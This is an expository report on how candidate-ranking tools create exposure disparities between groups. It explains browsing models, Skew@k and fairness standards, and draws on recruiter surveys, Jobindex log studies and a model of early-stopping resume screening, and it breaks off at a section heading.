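# Measuring exposure disparities in resume search and candidate ranking, and how the hiring context changes what they mean

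## How recruiters' tools rank people and how exposure is measured

When a recruiter types a search or submits a job posting, hiring software returns a list of candidates with the supposed best match at the top. Recruiters start there, and many stop before the end, so a candidate's place in the list affects whether anyone opens their profile. Researchers call the tendency to look at and choose candidates because they are near the top *position bias*. When a ranking also places one group lower than another, it creates an *exposure disparity*, meaning that women and men, or members of different ethnic groups, receive different amounts of recruiters' attention even though no one has been rejected.

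Computer scientists have worked on measuring exposure disparities in rankings since about 2017. LinkedIn built one of the measures into its search tool for recruiters, and outside researchers have audited LinkedIn and several job boards. Most of these measurements depend on an assumption about how far down the list a recruiter reads, and changing that assumption changes the size of the disparity and sometimes its direction.

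### Sourcing, screening and the path to a list

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska et al., 2025) divides hiring into sourcing, screening, selection and evaluation. Ranked lists are used mostly in the first two stages. In this report, *sourcing* means searching a database for people who have not applied for the job, though the survey also includes job advertising in the term. *Applicant screening* means reviewing people who have applied. In both stages, the recruiter is trying to narrow a large pool to a *shortlist*, the small set of candidates chosen for interview or closer review.

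A low rank affects candidates differently in sourcing and in applicant screening. Someone on the ninth page of a sourcing search never learns that the search took place, and so has no rejection to question. An applicant at least knows that an employer made a decision. A sourcing search also draws on everyone in the database, while applicant screening covers only those who applied. That is still a long list to read with care, since Fabris and colleagues put the average posting at more than 100 candidates. The distinction between the two is loose. Software that extracts skills from CVs and scores them against a job description is mainly a sourcing tool, but employers can just as easily run it on applicants.

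LinkedIn's recruiter search has a typical design, which Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) pieced together in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* from the company's technical publications, some of them several years old. The recruiter enters a query, such as one for people near New York with Python skills and three years in management. A search engine first retrieves a pool of members whose titles, skills and work history match, because scoring every member for every query would take too much computation. Machine-learned models then give each person in the pool a relevance score, and the system sorts by score. It may also change the order after scoring, which is called *re-ranking*, for example to meet a target for group representation. The recruiter sees the results 25 people at a time. LinkedIn's score combines estimates of whether the person is qualified and whether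 they are likely to respond to the recruiter, so a higher-ranked person is not necessarily a better candidate.

Other tools start from the job posting. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) describes the system at Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal. Its model takes the text of a job posting and a CV and outputs a matching score. The system suggests the few highest-scoring CVs from a database of more than 160,000 before the recruiter starts a manual search. The recruiter then contacts the people on the shortlist to encourage them to apply.

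A group can be disadvantaged at each of these steps. The retrieval step may miss its members, the scoring step may rank them low, and the recruiter may stop reading before reaching them. Exposure measures capture the combined effect of the last two. They usually take the retrieved pool as given, which matters a good deal when choosing a benchmark, as discussed below.

### Exposure and the assumed reader

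Most work on algorithmic fairness developed around yes-or-no decisions, where the natural comparison is between *selection rates*, the share of each group's candidates who pass a given stage. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) explains that such definitions transfer imperfectly to candidate matching because the tool produces an ordered list, and the people at the top get disproportionate attention whether or not anyone hires them. The usual quality scores for search engines do not detect unequal attention between groups, since a ranker can score well overall while systematically placing one group lower.

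*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the standard definition of exposure. Let v(j) be the fraction of readers who examine position j. A candidate's *exposure* is the value of v at the candidate's position. If the system varies its order from one search to the next, exposure is the average of v over the positions the candidate might occupy, weighted by how likely each is. A group's share of exposure is the sum of v over its members' positions, divided by the sum of v over all positions. The main difficulty is choosing a formula for v, called a *browsing model*, because different formulas give very different results for the same list.

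Take ten candidates, five women (W) and five men (M), in this order:

M M W M M W M W W W

The crudest browsing model, a cut at k, assumes that the reader looks at the first k people with equal care and at nobody else. With k = 5, women hold one of the five places, so they receive 20% of the exposure. They receive none with k = 2 and half with k = 10.

In a second model, attention falls slowly with position, with v(j) = 1/log(1 + j). Researchers took this logarithmic discount from the scoring of web search engines, where it gives more credit for good results near the top. With base-2 logarithms (the base doesn't affect the shares), the first position has a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.50 and the tenth 0.29. The women, at positions 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10, have a combined weight of 1.76 out of a total of 4.54, or 39%.

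In the third model, which is geometric, the recruiter always looks at the first candidate and after each one goes on to the next with probability g, so v(j) = g^(j−1). In an endless list, the recruiter views 1/(1 − g) candidates on average, which is two when g is 0.5 and ten when g is 0.9. In a list of ten, the average for g = 0.9 falls to about 6.5 because the list runs out. Women's share of exposure is 15% when g is 0.5, 41% when g is 0.9, and 50% if the recruiter reads everyone.

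So the same ranking can give the women in this list anywhere from 15% to 50% of the attention, or none if the recruiter stops after two people.

In *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation in Ranked Lists*, Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) argue persuasively that the logarithmic formula flattens out too early. In a list of 1,000, the first result carries only about ten times the weight of the last, so the final ten people together count for as much as the person at the top. The formula also has no adjustable parameter, so it assumes the same reading behavior on every site and for every task. They prefer the geometric model for long lists (their parameter λ is 1 − g) but do not insist on it. For very short lists they suggest equal weights, because they expect people to read the whole thing. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, combine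 two of the models, using geometric decay with g = 0.5 for the first five positions and zero attention after that. On the ten-candidate list, this gives women 13% of the attention.

An auditor could in principle measure v instead of assuming it, but Sapiezynski and colleagues list several obstacles: companies keep their click records private, clicks only approximate what a person has looked at, and eye-tracking studies are expensive. Results from one site also may not apply to another. Google's first result draws roughly 30% of clicks, and the pattern largely persists when experimenters reverse the order of results, which is strong evidence that position itself matters. But the same person may look at a few results when they want a quick answer from a web search and go through dozens of resumes when they have a job to fill.

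That difference is one of *use context*, which covers the task, the pool, the interface, the number of people needed and the time available. A Jobindex employee told Kaya and Bogers that the database held nine people for one specialised software job. Recruiters read a list that short in full, so position hardly matters. For a receptionist job, there might be so many candidates that nobody scrolls to the end, and position may then determine who is seen. One recruiter reported losing concentration "maybe around CV number 20", but a remark in an interview is weak evidence of *browsing depth*, the number of results a recruiter examines before stopping.

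*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) points to findings that visually striking items draw more attention than their position predicts, leaving less for the items next to them. None of the models above accounts for this.

### Skew@k and its relatives

Skew@k, a measure built for candidate search, uses the crudest browsing model, the cut at k. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, all at LinkedIn, defined it as follows:

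Skew@k = ln(group's share of the top k places ÷ group's reference share)

The *reference share* is the share of places or attention with which a group's actual share is compared. In the example, women are half of the ten, so their Skew@5 is ln(0.2/0.5), about −0.92. Zero means proportional representation, a negative value means the group has less than its reference share, and a positive value means it has more. The logarithm puts double and half the reference share at equal distances from zero. Raising e to the Skew value gives the ratio of the actual share to the reference share. Here e^−0.92 is about 0.40, so women have 40% of the top places that proportional representation would give them. Men have a Skew@5 of ln(0.8/0.5), about 0.47.

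*MinSkew@k* is the Skew@k of the group that is worst represented in the top k, here −0.92. MaxSkew@k is the value for the best represented group. MinSkew reduces each list to one number that an analyst can average over thousands of searches, as LinkedIn has done, but it doesn't show which group is worst represented. An average MinSkew below zero could come from lists that all underrepresent women, or from lists of which half underrepresent women and half underrepresent men.

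Geyik and colleagues themselves note that the result depends on k, and in a short list the dependence is severe. Women's skew in the example is −0.69 at k = 4, −0.92 at k = 5 and −0.41 at k = 6, because the sixth person is a woman. At k = 2 there are no women, and the logarithm of zero does not exist, so the analyst has to patch the formula. (Readers who check the original paper will find a worked example that gives the natural logarithm of 0.5 as about −0.3. That is the base-10 value; the natural logarithm is −0.69.)

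A less obvious weakness is that Skew@k ignores order inside the top k. If the first and third candidates swap places, so that the list begins W M M M M, Skew@5 stays at −0.92, but women's share of exposure for the impatient reader with g = 0.5 jumps from 15% to 52%. One woman gets nearly all of that exposure and the other four still get almost none, which is a reason to be careful with group totals of any kind.

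Some measures cover the whole list. NDKL, from the same LinkedIn paper, compares the group mix at every depth with the desired mix and gives early positions more weight. It does not distinguish a list that favours men from its mirror image that favours women. Fabris and colleagues describe a simpler measure, the difference between the two groups' log-discounted weights, which for the example is 1.76 − 2.78, or about −1.0. They sensibly recommend measuring at the cut-off if the tool always passes on a fixed number of people, and using a measure that covers many depths if recruiters use the tool unpredictably.

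### What would a fair share be?

A disparity is a gap between what a group gets and what it ought to get, and researchers disagree about the second part.

The simplest standard gives each group exposure in proportion to its size, so the average woman gets as much as the average man. Singh and Joachims illustrate its appeal with six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run the search would find the person relevant. Sorting by score puts the men first. Singh and Joachims report that the women then receive 30% less exposure, but the paper's logarithmic discount gives about 45% less. Either way, an average difference of 0.03 in relevance produces a large difference in opportunity. Equalizing average exposure removes this difference, and in a near-identical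 version of the example it makes the ranking only about 0.4% less useful to employers.

This standard works poorly when the groups differ in relevance, because it doesn't take relevance into account. When Singh and Joachims lower the three women's scores to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, they get exactly the same "fair" ranking as before, with roughly every second place going to someone almost no employer wants. Recruiters would soon stop trusting a tool that ranked people this way.

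Their alternative makes exposure proportional to merit by requiring the ratio of average exposure to average relevance to be the same for both groups. For the original six applicants, this would give women 49% of the exposure, compared with 36% when applicants are sorted by score. The appeal is that differences in attention stay in proportion to differences in score. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the methods, states the underlying value judgement that candidates should receive only as much exposure as they "deserve" based on their relevance.

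The result then depends on the scores. One problem is that proportionality needs a scale with a meaningful zero. The probability that an employer will find a candidate relevant has one, but the raw output of a matching model often doesn't. If an engineer stretches the six scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, the order stays the same, but the women's merit-based share drops from 49% to 20%. The same list, which gave women less exposure than their merit-based share before the change, now gives them more.

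The scores themselves can also be biased. Singh and Joachims acknowledge in a footnote that the men's tiny advantage could come from 3% of employers being biased against women, but they set the problem aside. It is hard to ignore, because developers train these models on records of past hiring. Fabris and colleagues describe how such records can mislead: career gaps fall mainly on women with caring duties, too few women hold senior posts, and people who use a platform less have thin profiles. Kaya and Bogers make the same objection to using "qualified" as a condition, since work histories from a male-dominated past will make men look better qualified. Applying a merit standard to biased scores makes the bias look legitimate. Biega and colleagues generally favour merit, but they recommend equal attention for everyone when one suspects a bias in the ranking and cannot confidently correct it.

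Attention falls steeply from one position to the next while relevance often does not, so almno single list can give everyone a proportionate share; two equally good candidates, for example, cannot both come first. Biega and colleagues therefore ask that each person's total attention over a series of rankings be proportional to that person's total relevance over the same series. Their algorithm tracks these totals and moves up people who have received less than their share, within a limit on how much worse any one ranking may get. Suppose the ten-candidate list appears today, and tomorrow's search returns the same people with the positions of men and women swapped: W W M W W M W M M M. Over the two days, each sex gets exactly half the exposure under every browsing model. Because the standard applies to each person, it would also detect the case in which one woman at the top receives her group's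 whole share.

In hiring, though, people may wait too long for the exposure they are owed. In a simulation with 100 equally relevant people and a reader who looks only at the first, exposure evened out once every 100 rankings. When relevance fell steeply down the list, the algorithm could reorder people only under the loosest limits on quality loss. Biega and colleagues found that balancing took longer on data from a question-and-answer site, where each person appeared in few rankings. A job seeker who matches four searches this month is in the same position. The added exposure may also come in a search for a worse job, or after the person has stopped looking. *What's in a Query* (2025) continues this line of work and uses the logarithmic discount as one possible model of attention.

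Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, use a newer standard, testing whether rank still depends on gender or race after accounting for task-relevant features. Their method separates direct influence from influence that runs through those features. Direct influence is close to what many people mean by discrimination, but the test does not measure how much attention applicants receive. Singh and Joachims' six applicants are ranked strictly by relevance, so if relevance counts as the task feature, gender has no direct influence on their rank, and the women still get 45% less exposure than the men.

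### The reference share

Anyone who settles on proportionality to group size must still choose a population in which to measure each group's share. The usual choices are the pool that the search returned, the qualified workforce for the occupation, and the general population. Geyik and colleagues add that the target could also come from a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment, and their formulas work with any of these targets.

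The table below divides women's share of exposure in the ten-candidate list by three possible reference shares. The 50% column uses women's share of the returned pool, and also works for the general population. The 30% and 70% columns are for hypothetical occupations in which women make up that share of qualified workers. A value of 1.00 means women's exposure is proportional to their reference share, and a lower value means they get less.

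| Assumed reader | Women's share of exposure | Reference 30% | Reference 50% | Reference 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, g = 0.5 | 15% | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Reads the top five only | 20% | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Logarithmic discount | 39% | 1.29 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Geometric, g = 0.9 | 41% | 1.38 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Reads everyone | 50% | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

In the 30% column, an impatient recruiter gives women half the exposure they are due, and a patient one gives them over a third more than they are due. The switch from too little to too much comes at g of about 0.76, which corresponds to a recruiter who looks at roughly four people. Sapiezynski and colleagues concluded that the same list can look biased for or against a group depending on who reads it. Their test finds the reader behavior that would make the list fair, then checks whether real users behave that way.

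Auditors mostly choose the pool of people the search returned, because they can count it. The choice can also be defended on principle, because if everyone in the pool meets the recruiter's criteria, matching its mix gives qualified women and qualified men the same chance of a high place. Several of the people Kaya and Bogers interviewed came up with this rule unprompted. One said that if five of the 25 qualified people in the database are women, it is normal for one in five of those contacted to be a woman. Another observed that a half-male list of nurses would over-represent men.

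But the tool itself selects the pool. In the 70% column, women make up 70% of the workforce but only 50% of the search results, so a good part of the loss happened before the ranking began. If the pool is the baseline, the list still counts as perfectly proportional for a recruiter who reads all of it. Sapiezynski and colleagues concede that, with this baseline, the measure shows only how well a ranking represents the vendor's own data, and they want auditors to check the data and the retrieval step first.

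Workforce figures avoid that problem where they exist. There is a national ratio for certified nurses in the United States, about 9.5 women to each man, but no figure for the paper's example of Android developers in Greenville, Alabama, with three years' experience. Workforce figures also reflect whatever kept people out of the occupation. A benchmark based on the general population avoids this, but it ignores who can do the job, and meeting it in a heavily segregated trade may require more candidates from one group than the database holds.

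Small errors in the reference share also matter, especially for small groups. Behzad and colleagues warn that the logarithm in Skew@k makes it very sensitive to a wrong estimate. If a group makes up 5% of the pool but an auditor estimates 7%, a perfectly proportional list has a skew of −0.34, which wrongly implies that the group is missing nearly 30% of its places. The same two-point overestimate for a group that makes up half the pool gives a skew of −0.04.

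## How far down the list recruiters read

How far a recruiter reads affects the size of a disparity in practice, and can determine whether the same list favours or disadvantages women. Researchers have studied reading depth by asking recruiters and by counting their actions in job portal logs. Both methods show that recruiters read much further down the list than people searching the web, but they give different results on how closely recruiters read.

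### What recruiters report

In *Searching for talent*, Russell-Rose and Chamberlain asked recruiters 40 questions about how they source candidates. They found respondents through social media and a commercial panel of human-resources staff in North America, and received 64 usable responses. They date the survey to the summer of 2015 in their first paper and to 2016 in a later one. The median respondent had ten years' experience. Most respondents used job boards (77%) and social networks such as LinkedIn (73%).

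The median recruiter examined 30 results per query and thought a query should ideally return 33. Judging one result took five minutes. A typical search task took three hours and involved five queries. Each query took about five minutes to write, because recruiters write long queries that join alternative job titles and skills with AND and OR.

Recruiters' answers vary widely around the median of 30. *Information Retrieval in the Workplace*, by Russell-Rose, Chamberlain and Azzopardi, reports that the middle half of the answers range from 10 to 100. This suggests, roughly, that three-quarters of recruiters reach the tenth result, half reach the 30th and a quarter reach the 100th. The geometric reader with g = 0.9 from the previous section reaches the tenth result 39% of the time and the 30th only 5% of the time. With g = 0.5, the reader almost never reaches the tenth. If the recruiters' answers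 are even roughly right, an audit that assumes such an impatient reader overstates how much the first few places matter in sourcing.

The curve is based on the assumption that people read from the top down, but many say they don't. When asked which result they open first, 56% chose the one that looks most relevant, 28% the first in the list, 9% the one from the most trustworthy source and 5% the most recent. Someone who picks the most relevant-looking result has to scan several summaries first, probably near the top. Russell-Rose and Chamberlain take the 28% as a sign that these recruiters trust the search engine's order. With these recruiters, the top-ranked result has an advantage that a count of results examined doesn't capture.

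Half the recruiters said a task was complete when they had found a specific result, 38% when they could find no new relevant results, and 11% when the allotted time ran out. The most common answer is odd for someone assembling a shortlist. Russell-Rose and Chamberlain modelled the questionnaire on one for patent searchers, who sometimes need only one document, and recruiters may have understood the option as "when I had found what I needed".

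That would fit what the paper calls *satisficing*, which means looking until there are enough qualified people instead of trying to find all of them. One respondent described the work as "a trade-off between time and quality of results". How far a recruiter reads then depends partly on the ranking. A recruiter who wants 20 suitable people stops after 40 results if every second one is suitable, and after 100 if only one in five is. A vendor that puts more suitable people at the top may therefore reduce the attention everyone further down receives.

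### Why other professions read further

Russell-Rose and colleagues asked legal researchers, as well as healthcare librarians and information specialists, much the same questions, and added answers from an earlier survey of patent searchers. The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| | Legal researchers | Recruiters | Patent searchers | Healthcare librarians |
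|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results examined | 21 (10–50) | 30 (10–100) | 100 (30–300) | 175 (75–500) |
| Minutes per result | 5 (3–15) | 5 (2–23) | 5 (1–10) | 3 (1–5) |
| Queries per task | 3 (2–3.5) | 5 (3.3–10) | 15 (6.5–25) | 15 (9.1–30) |
| Hours per task | 0.3 (0.1–0.5) | 3 (1.5–5) | 12 (6–24) | 4 (2–6.5) |

The differences come mainly from the consequences of missing a result. Healthcare librarians search for studies to include in systematic reviews, which are meant to cover all the research on a question, and a missed study can leave clinical guidelines based on incomplete evidence. They have to show that their search was comprehensive. They spend less time on each result, possibly because they do only the first screening and colleagues reread the papers they keep.

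Patent searchers examine fewer results than the librarians do, even though overlooking an earlier patent can expose the client to a lawsuit. Russell-Rose and colleagues attribute this to tasks such as challenging a patent's validity, where one "knock out" document may be enough. Legal researchers need recent authorities that are still valid, and they stop once they have them.

A recruiter loses little by missing a good candidate if the shortlist already holds enough others. Most of the harm falls on the missed candidate, and recruiters face less regulatory pressure than librarians or patent searchers to account for how they searched. Recruiters and legal researchers, who read the fewest results, also value relevance ranking more than librarians and patent searchers do. The latter two rated it the least important search feature because they cannot see or reproduce how the software orders the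 results.

The medians come from samples of 64 to 108 people. The means are useless because one recruiter's answer of 100,000 results accounts for about four-fifths of the recruiters' mean of 1,912. Russell-Rose and colleagues found no significant difference across all four professions, but an answer that large would hide almost any difference between the means.

### What the logs record

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex completed between April 2023 and July 2025. Per job, recruiters viewed 106 CVs on average (median 84), clicked on 24 (median 16) and contacted 23 (median 21). "Viewed" means that the recruiter saw the candidate's summary in a list, perhaps only at a glance.

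At the median, recruiters contacted more people than they clicked on, so they must have chosen some candidates from the summary alone. Jobindex's summary shows work experience, education and skills, but hides names, photos and gender. The number contacted also reflects the company's instruction to recruiters to contact 15 to 25 people per job.

These totals cover every search the recruiter ran for a job, so they don't show how far anyone read in a single list. *An Exploration of the Information Seeking Behavior of Recruiters* (Bogers and Kaya, 2021) partly answers that question with observations of five Jobindex recruiters at work. Several wanted at least 20 people on the shortlist because only about one in ten replied to messages. To find those 20, they preferred a search to return between 50 and 150 results. They added keywords or filters when it returned more and removed some when it returned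 fewer.

Recruiters partly set the length of the list they read. A recruiter who filters several hundred results down to 100 has already removed most of the people whose low rank would have counted against them, so the filters matter as much as the ranking. Three of the five recruiters found the salary filter among the most useful, and two preferred to start with job seekers who had marked the employer as one they admired or wanted to work for. If women and men state different salary expectations, a salary filter will produce a difference in who gets seen, and Skew@k computed on the filtered list will not measure it.

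How long a recruiter searches depends on which service the employer buys. Jobindex sells a light "matching" service, in which a recruiter searches for at most 60 minutes, and a "recruiting" service, which includes three to four hours of searching. One recruiter estimated that he reformulated his query four times for the first and about 15 times for the second. The same CV may therefore have a much better chance of turning up when the employer has bought the longer search.

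Recruiters' attention also changes during a task. Kaya and Bogers (2023) analysed Jobindex's logs in *Understanding Recruiters' Information Seeking Behavior in Talent Search* and found that recruiters used more filters, wrote longer and more varied queries and spent more time assessing candidates near the end of a session than at the start. Bogers, Kaya and Gäde (2025) found a similar pattern in close to 18,000 search tasks in *From Queries to Candidates*. Recruiters ran several queries per session, sessions could last for hours, and the time spent on each query increased as a session went on. A candidate who first appears in the last search of a session may therefore get a longer look than one in the same position in the first search, so one browsing model won't describe a whole task well.

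People searching the web behave very differently from recruiters. *Ordinary Search Engine Users Carrying Out Complex Search Tasks* (2012) reviews log studies in which most sessions were short, queries averaged about two words, and users tended to look only at the first few results.

*Understanding User Behavior in Job and Talent Search* (Spina, Maistro and colleagues, 2017) compares about 1.2 million searches that employers made on SEEK, an Australian job site, in the first four months of 2016 with logs from the Russian web search engine Yandex. Clicks were concentrated near the top in both, but on SEEK they fell off less steeply and did not drop sharply at the end of a page, where web users usually give up. Employers went further down the list than job seekers did.

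SEEK shows 20 results per page and Yandex shows ten, which Spina and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain the gentler slope. They also counted only result pages with at least one click, which leaves out every case where an employer looked through the results and clicked on nobody. Still, the comparison is good reason not to apply a web-search attention curve to recruiters unchanged.

### How depth changes a gender gap at Jobindex

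The Jobindex logs also provide one measurement of how a gender disparity changes with depth. Since 2023, the company's software has drawn up a list of 100 recommended CVs for each job. Kaya and Bogers compared women's and men's chances of being on the full list, then of being in its top part, cut at the number of people the recruiter contacted for that job (typically about 21). Women's chance was 0.64 times men's for the full list and 0.70 times men's for the top part.

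At Jobindex, a recruiter who reads further sees a slightly less balanced set of people, whereas in the previous section's ten-candidate example, reading further brought in more women. Whether deeper reading helps the group with less exposure depends on where its members are in the list. Part of the small difference at Jobindex may come from the calculation, because jobs with many contacts weigh more in the second figure than in the first.

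The reference group for these ratios is also crude, because it includes everyone with a CV online, whatever their occupation. If Jobindex handles many vacancies in trades where few women work, the ratio for women will be below 1 even with a neutral ranking. Changes from one stage to the next are easier to interpret. When recruiters searched for themselves instead of using the recommendations, the ratio was 0.69 among the people they viewed and 0.81 among those they contacted, so the women they viewed were somewhat more likely than the men to get a message.

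### Five minutes or half a minute

Five minutes per result is hard to reconcile with the median of 31 seconds per resume that Li, Raymond and Bergman cite in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), a study of resume-screening algorithms that they have since revised.

That figure comes from an experiment by Lerner and Bergman, in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, published by the interview-practice company interviewing.io. They paid 76 technical recruiters to judge about 30 engineers' resumes each, with a bonus for accurate predictions. The recruiters said whether they would interview each person and how likely that person was to pass a technical interview. Over nearly 2,200 evaluations, the median time was 25 seconds for people they would interview and 44 seconds for people they would reject.

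Other estimates differ even more. Lerner's earlier experiment, *Resumes suck. Here's the data*, found a median of 1 minute 40 seconds, with in-house recruiters fastest and agency recruiters slowest, though about half of the judgments came from engineers and hiring managers. Russell-Rose and Chamberlain mention an eye-tracking study by the job site TheLadders that put the average as low as seven seconds. They suspect their own respondents may have wanted to appear diligent, but they also doubt the seven-second figure, because time spent looking at a document may not include all the time spent thinking about it or returning to it later.

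The survey's numbers are also inconsistent with each other. Five queries with 30 results each, at five minutes per result, would take 12.5 hours, but the same recruiters reported three hours per task. Medians of separate answers need not multiply exactly, but a fourfold gap is too large to explain that way. Legal researchers' answers show a similar mismatch, since 21 results at five minutes each would take an hour and three-quarters, against a reported task time of about 20 minutes. Because the mismatch appears in both professions, it is unlikely to come only from recruiters overstating how thorough they are. Russell-Rose and colleagues intended "search task" to mean writing and running the queries, before analysis of the results, and they suspect that some respondents understood the term differently.

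Recruiters most likely glance at about 30 summaries and spend several minutes on each of the few profiles they open. The Jobindex counts are consistent with this. At five minutes each, the 84 CVs viewed would take seven hours, but the longer service allows only three or four. The 16 CVs clicked would take 80 minutes, which fits within the longer service but not the 60-minute one.

The 31-second figure is a better guide than the survey to how long a technical recruiter spends on an open resume, but it doesn't measure how far down a list recruiters read. Lerner and Bergman gave each recruiter a set of resumes to judge, so nobody had to scroll down to find the next candidate or decide when to stop.

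In their experiment, recruiters' yes-or-no decisions matched the engineer's result in a practice interview 55% of the time, and two recruiters who saw the same resume agreed 64% of the time. Evaluations that took longer than 45 seconds tended to be more accurate. Whether a candidate advances after a hurried recruiter sees their resume depends a good deal on who the recruiter is.

Reading time can also differ between groups. Li and colleagues cite a study in Eastern Europe in which hiring managers paid less attention to resumes with Roma-sounding names. Browsing models assign the same exposure to two people at the same rank, so they don't capture this disparity.

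### Several searches for one job

A recruiter who reads 30 results in each of five searches may see as few as 30 different people, if every search returns the same people at the top, or as many as 150, if no one appears twice. Russell-Rose and colleagues note that recruiters' queries are usually successive versions of a single search string, so the results probably overlap a good deal. The median of 84 CVs viewed per job at Jobindex is about halfway between these limits, although recruiters there can also look at the recommended list. How far a recruiter reads in one list therefore understates how many people they see before settling on a shortlist.

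Repeated searching can also shrink a disparity. Suppose a man has a 20% chance of appearing in the part of the list that the recruiter reads, and a woman has a 10% chance. After five searches that each reshuffle the candidates independently, he has a 67% chance of having been seen at least once and she has a 41% chance, so she is about 39% less likely to be seen, compared with 50% after one search. If all five searches produce the same order, she remains 50% less likely to be seen.

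Real tasks fall somewhere in between, depending on why a candidate ranks low. A woman whose CV uses a different word for the same skill may move up the list when the recruiter adds that word to the query. A woman whom the model scores low because of a career gap will probably stay low however the recruiter phrases the search. An audit that runs one query per job can't distinguish these cases, even though the recruiter may well find the first woman before filling the shortlist.

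### When software reads first

AI sourcing assistants such as LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant can take over part of the reading. If an assistant goes through the whole pool and forwards 20 people to the recruiter, only those 20 have any chance of being seen, and how far the recruiter reads matters only among them. A cut at k, the crudest browsing model, would then describe the first step exactly, with k equal to 20. An auditor of that step would need to know how many people the assistant forwards, which the vendor or the employer sets, and would not have to estimate how far recruiters read.

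Jobindex set the length of its list of recommended candidates at 100 after checking how many CVs recruiters had viewed in 33,569 earlier jobs, so that someone who relied on the list alone would still see about as many people as before. Recruiters consulted the list in only 37,070 of the 58,765 jobs (63%), and could then search the database themselves.

The people recruiters contacted were more balanced by gender in jobs where the recruiters had consulted the list (a ratio of 0.85) than in jobs where they had skipped it (0.81). In the jobs where they had consulted it, the ratio was 0.79 for people contacted from the list and 0.88 for those the recruiters found afterwards in their own searches. Kaya and Bogers conclude that looking at the recommendations first benefits the searching that follows. They may be right, but recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the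 job seemed and on its industry, so the two sets of jobs could easily have differed in how many suitable women were available. To test whether the list itself improves the balance, a company would have to assign it to jobs at random.

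## Reading the whole list or stopping early at a European company

A recruiter who stops after finding enough suitable people can pick different candidates from one who reads the whole list, even if they agree about every candidate. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2025) model the consequences in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, drawing on the hiring office of a large European company. The initial screening order is the order in which candidates appear before anyone has assessed them. The company's software sorted applicants by surname unless someone changed the setting, so the case also shows how position can affect who is selected without a ranking model.

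### How the HR officers worked

In an earlier version with the same title, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) call the company G and place it in the Fortune Global 500. The researchers interviewed the company's HR officers and often sat in on screening sessions, at first to look for tasks to automate. Everyone involved soon doubted that the available data and tools could replace the officers, and the researchers turned to studying how the officers did the job.

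An officer narrowed a pool of applicants to a group worth interviewing. For a junior post, that usually meant finding 15 to 30 people among 500 within a couple of hours. The hiring manager supplied the minimum requirements. In the paper's example, a junior data scientist needs two of four qualifications: good English, a technical degree, Python skills and knowledge of EU banking rules. An engineer with good English passes without any Python, while a philosophy graduate with good English and no Python does not. The officers did not need to decide who was best, because interviews and aptitude tests came later.

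Some officers kept the list in alphabetical order, while one preferred to sort it by application date. One officer liked to read the whole list, and another stopped after reaching the required number of candidates. Each officer kept the same habits across vacancies, so an applicant named Zimmermann would be near the bottom every time an officer who used alphabetical order handled the job.

The officers aimed to spend about a minute on each profile, so reading 500 would take more than eight hours. In two hours, an officer can read 120 profiles and will find 20 suitable people only if at least one in six meets the requirements. Reading every profile is realistic for a small pool, such as the 25 or fewer candidates the company could expect for a data science director, but for a junior post the officer more or less has to stop early to meet the timetable.

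The company also treated its diversity targets as performance indicators. HR aimed for lists that were half women and half men where possible. The officers could see each applicant's gender, and they sometimes applied different minimum requirements to men and women to reach the target.

### Best-k and good-k

The model turns the officers' two reading habits into two tasks. In both, k is the number of people the officer must select.

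In *best-k*, the officer scores every candidate in the pool and takes the k with the highest scores. In *good-k*, the officer goes through the pool in the order given, takes each candidate whose score reaches a fixed threshold, and stops once k have passed.

Suppose an officer needs three people from a pool of eight, and the threshold is 60.

| Candidate | Score | Place by surname | Place by application date |
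|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 64 | 1 | 8 |
| Bianchi | 52 | 2 | 2 |
| Costa | 71 | 3 | 6 |
| Dubois | 66 | 4 | 7 |
| Evans | 58 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreau | 83 | 6 | 4 |
| Novak | 62 | 7 | 3 |
| Weber | 90 | 8 | 1 |

Best-k gives Weber, Moreau and Costa whether the list is sorted by surname or application date, because the officer reads all eight profiles before choosing. With good-k, the officer stops after four profiles in both cases. Sorting by surname gives Adler, Costa and Dubois, and the officer never sees Moreau or Weber. Sorting by application date gives Weber, Novak and Moreau. The two good-k shortlists have nobody in common, although the candidates and the officer's standard are the same.

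Alvarez and Ruggieri measure the quality of a selection by adding up its scores. Here the total is 244 for best-k. For good-k it is 201 when the list is read by surname and 235 when it is read by date. Good-k guarantees a total of only k times the threshold, or 180. An officer who only needs enough people to interview may be quite happy with that total, since good-k never takes more reading than best-k and usually takes much less.

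Good-k also implies its own browsing model. The officer reaches a given position if fewer than k of the people above it were suitable. When half the pool is suitable and the officer needs 20 people, the officer has a 97% chance of reaching the 30th profile, a 44% chance of reaching the 41st and an 8% chance of reaching the 50th. Attention stays almost level and then drops sharply over a short stretch of the list, whereas in the geometric model it falls from the first profile on. As with any satisficing reader, the position of this drop depends on how many suitable people the pool holds.

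The starting order may be alphabetical, but Alvarez and colleagues note that it now often comes from an online platform or a database query. If a tool sorts candidates by the same scores the officer would have given them, good-k and best-k select the same people. If the tool ranks suitable women too low, a good-k officer carries that error into the shortlist, but a best-k officer who assesses candidates independently corrects it. A measured exposure disparity therefore matters much more when the officer stops early.

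### A screener who gets tired

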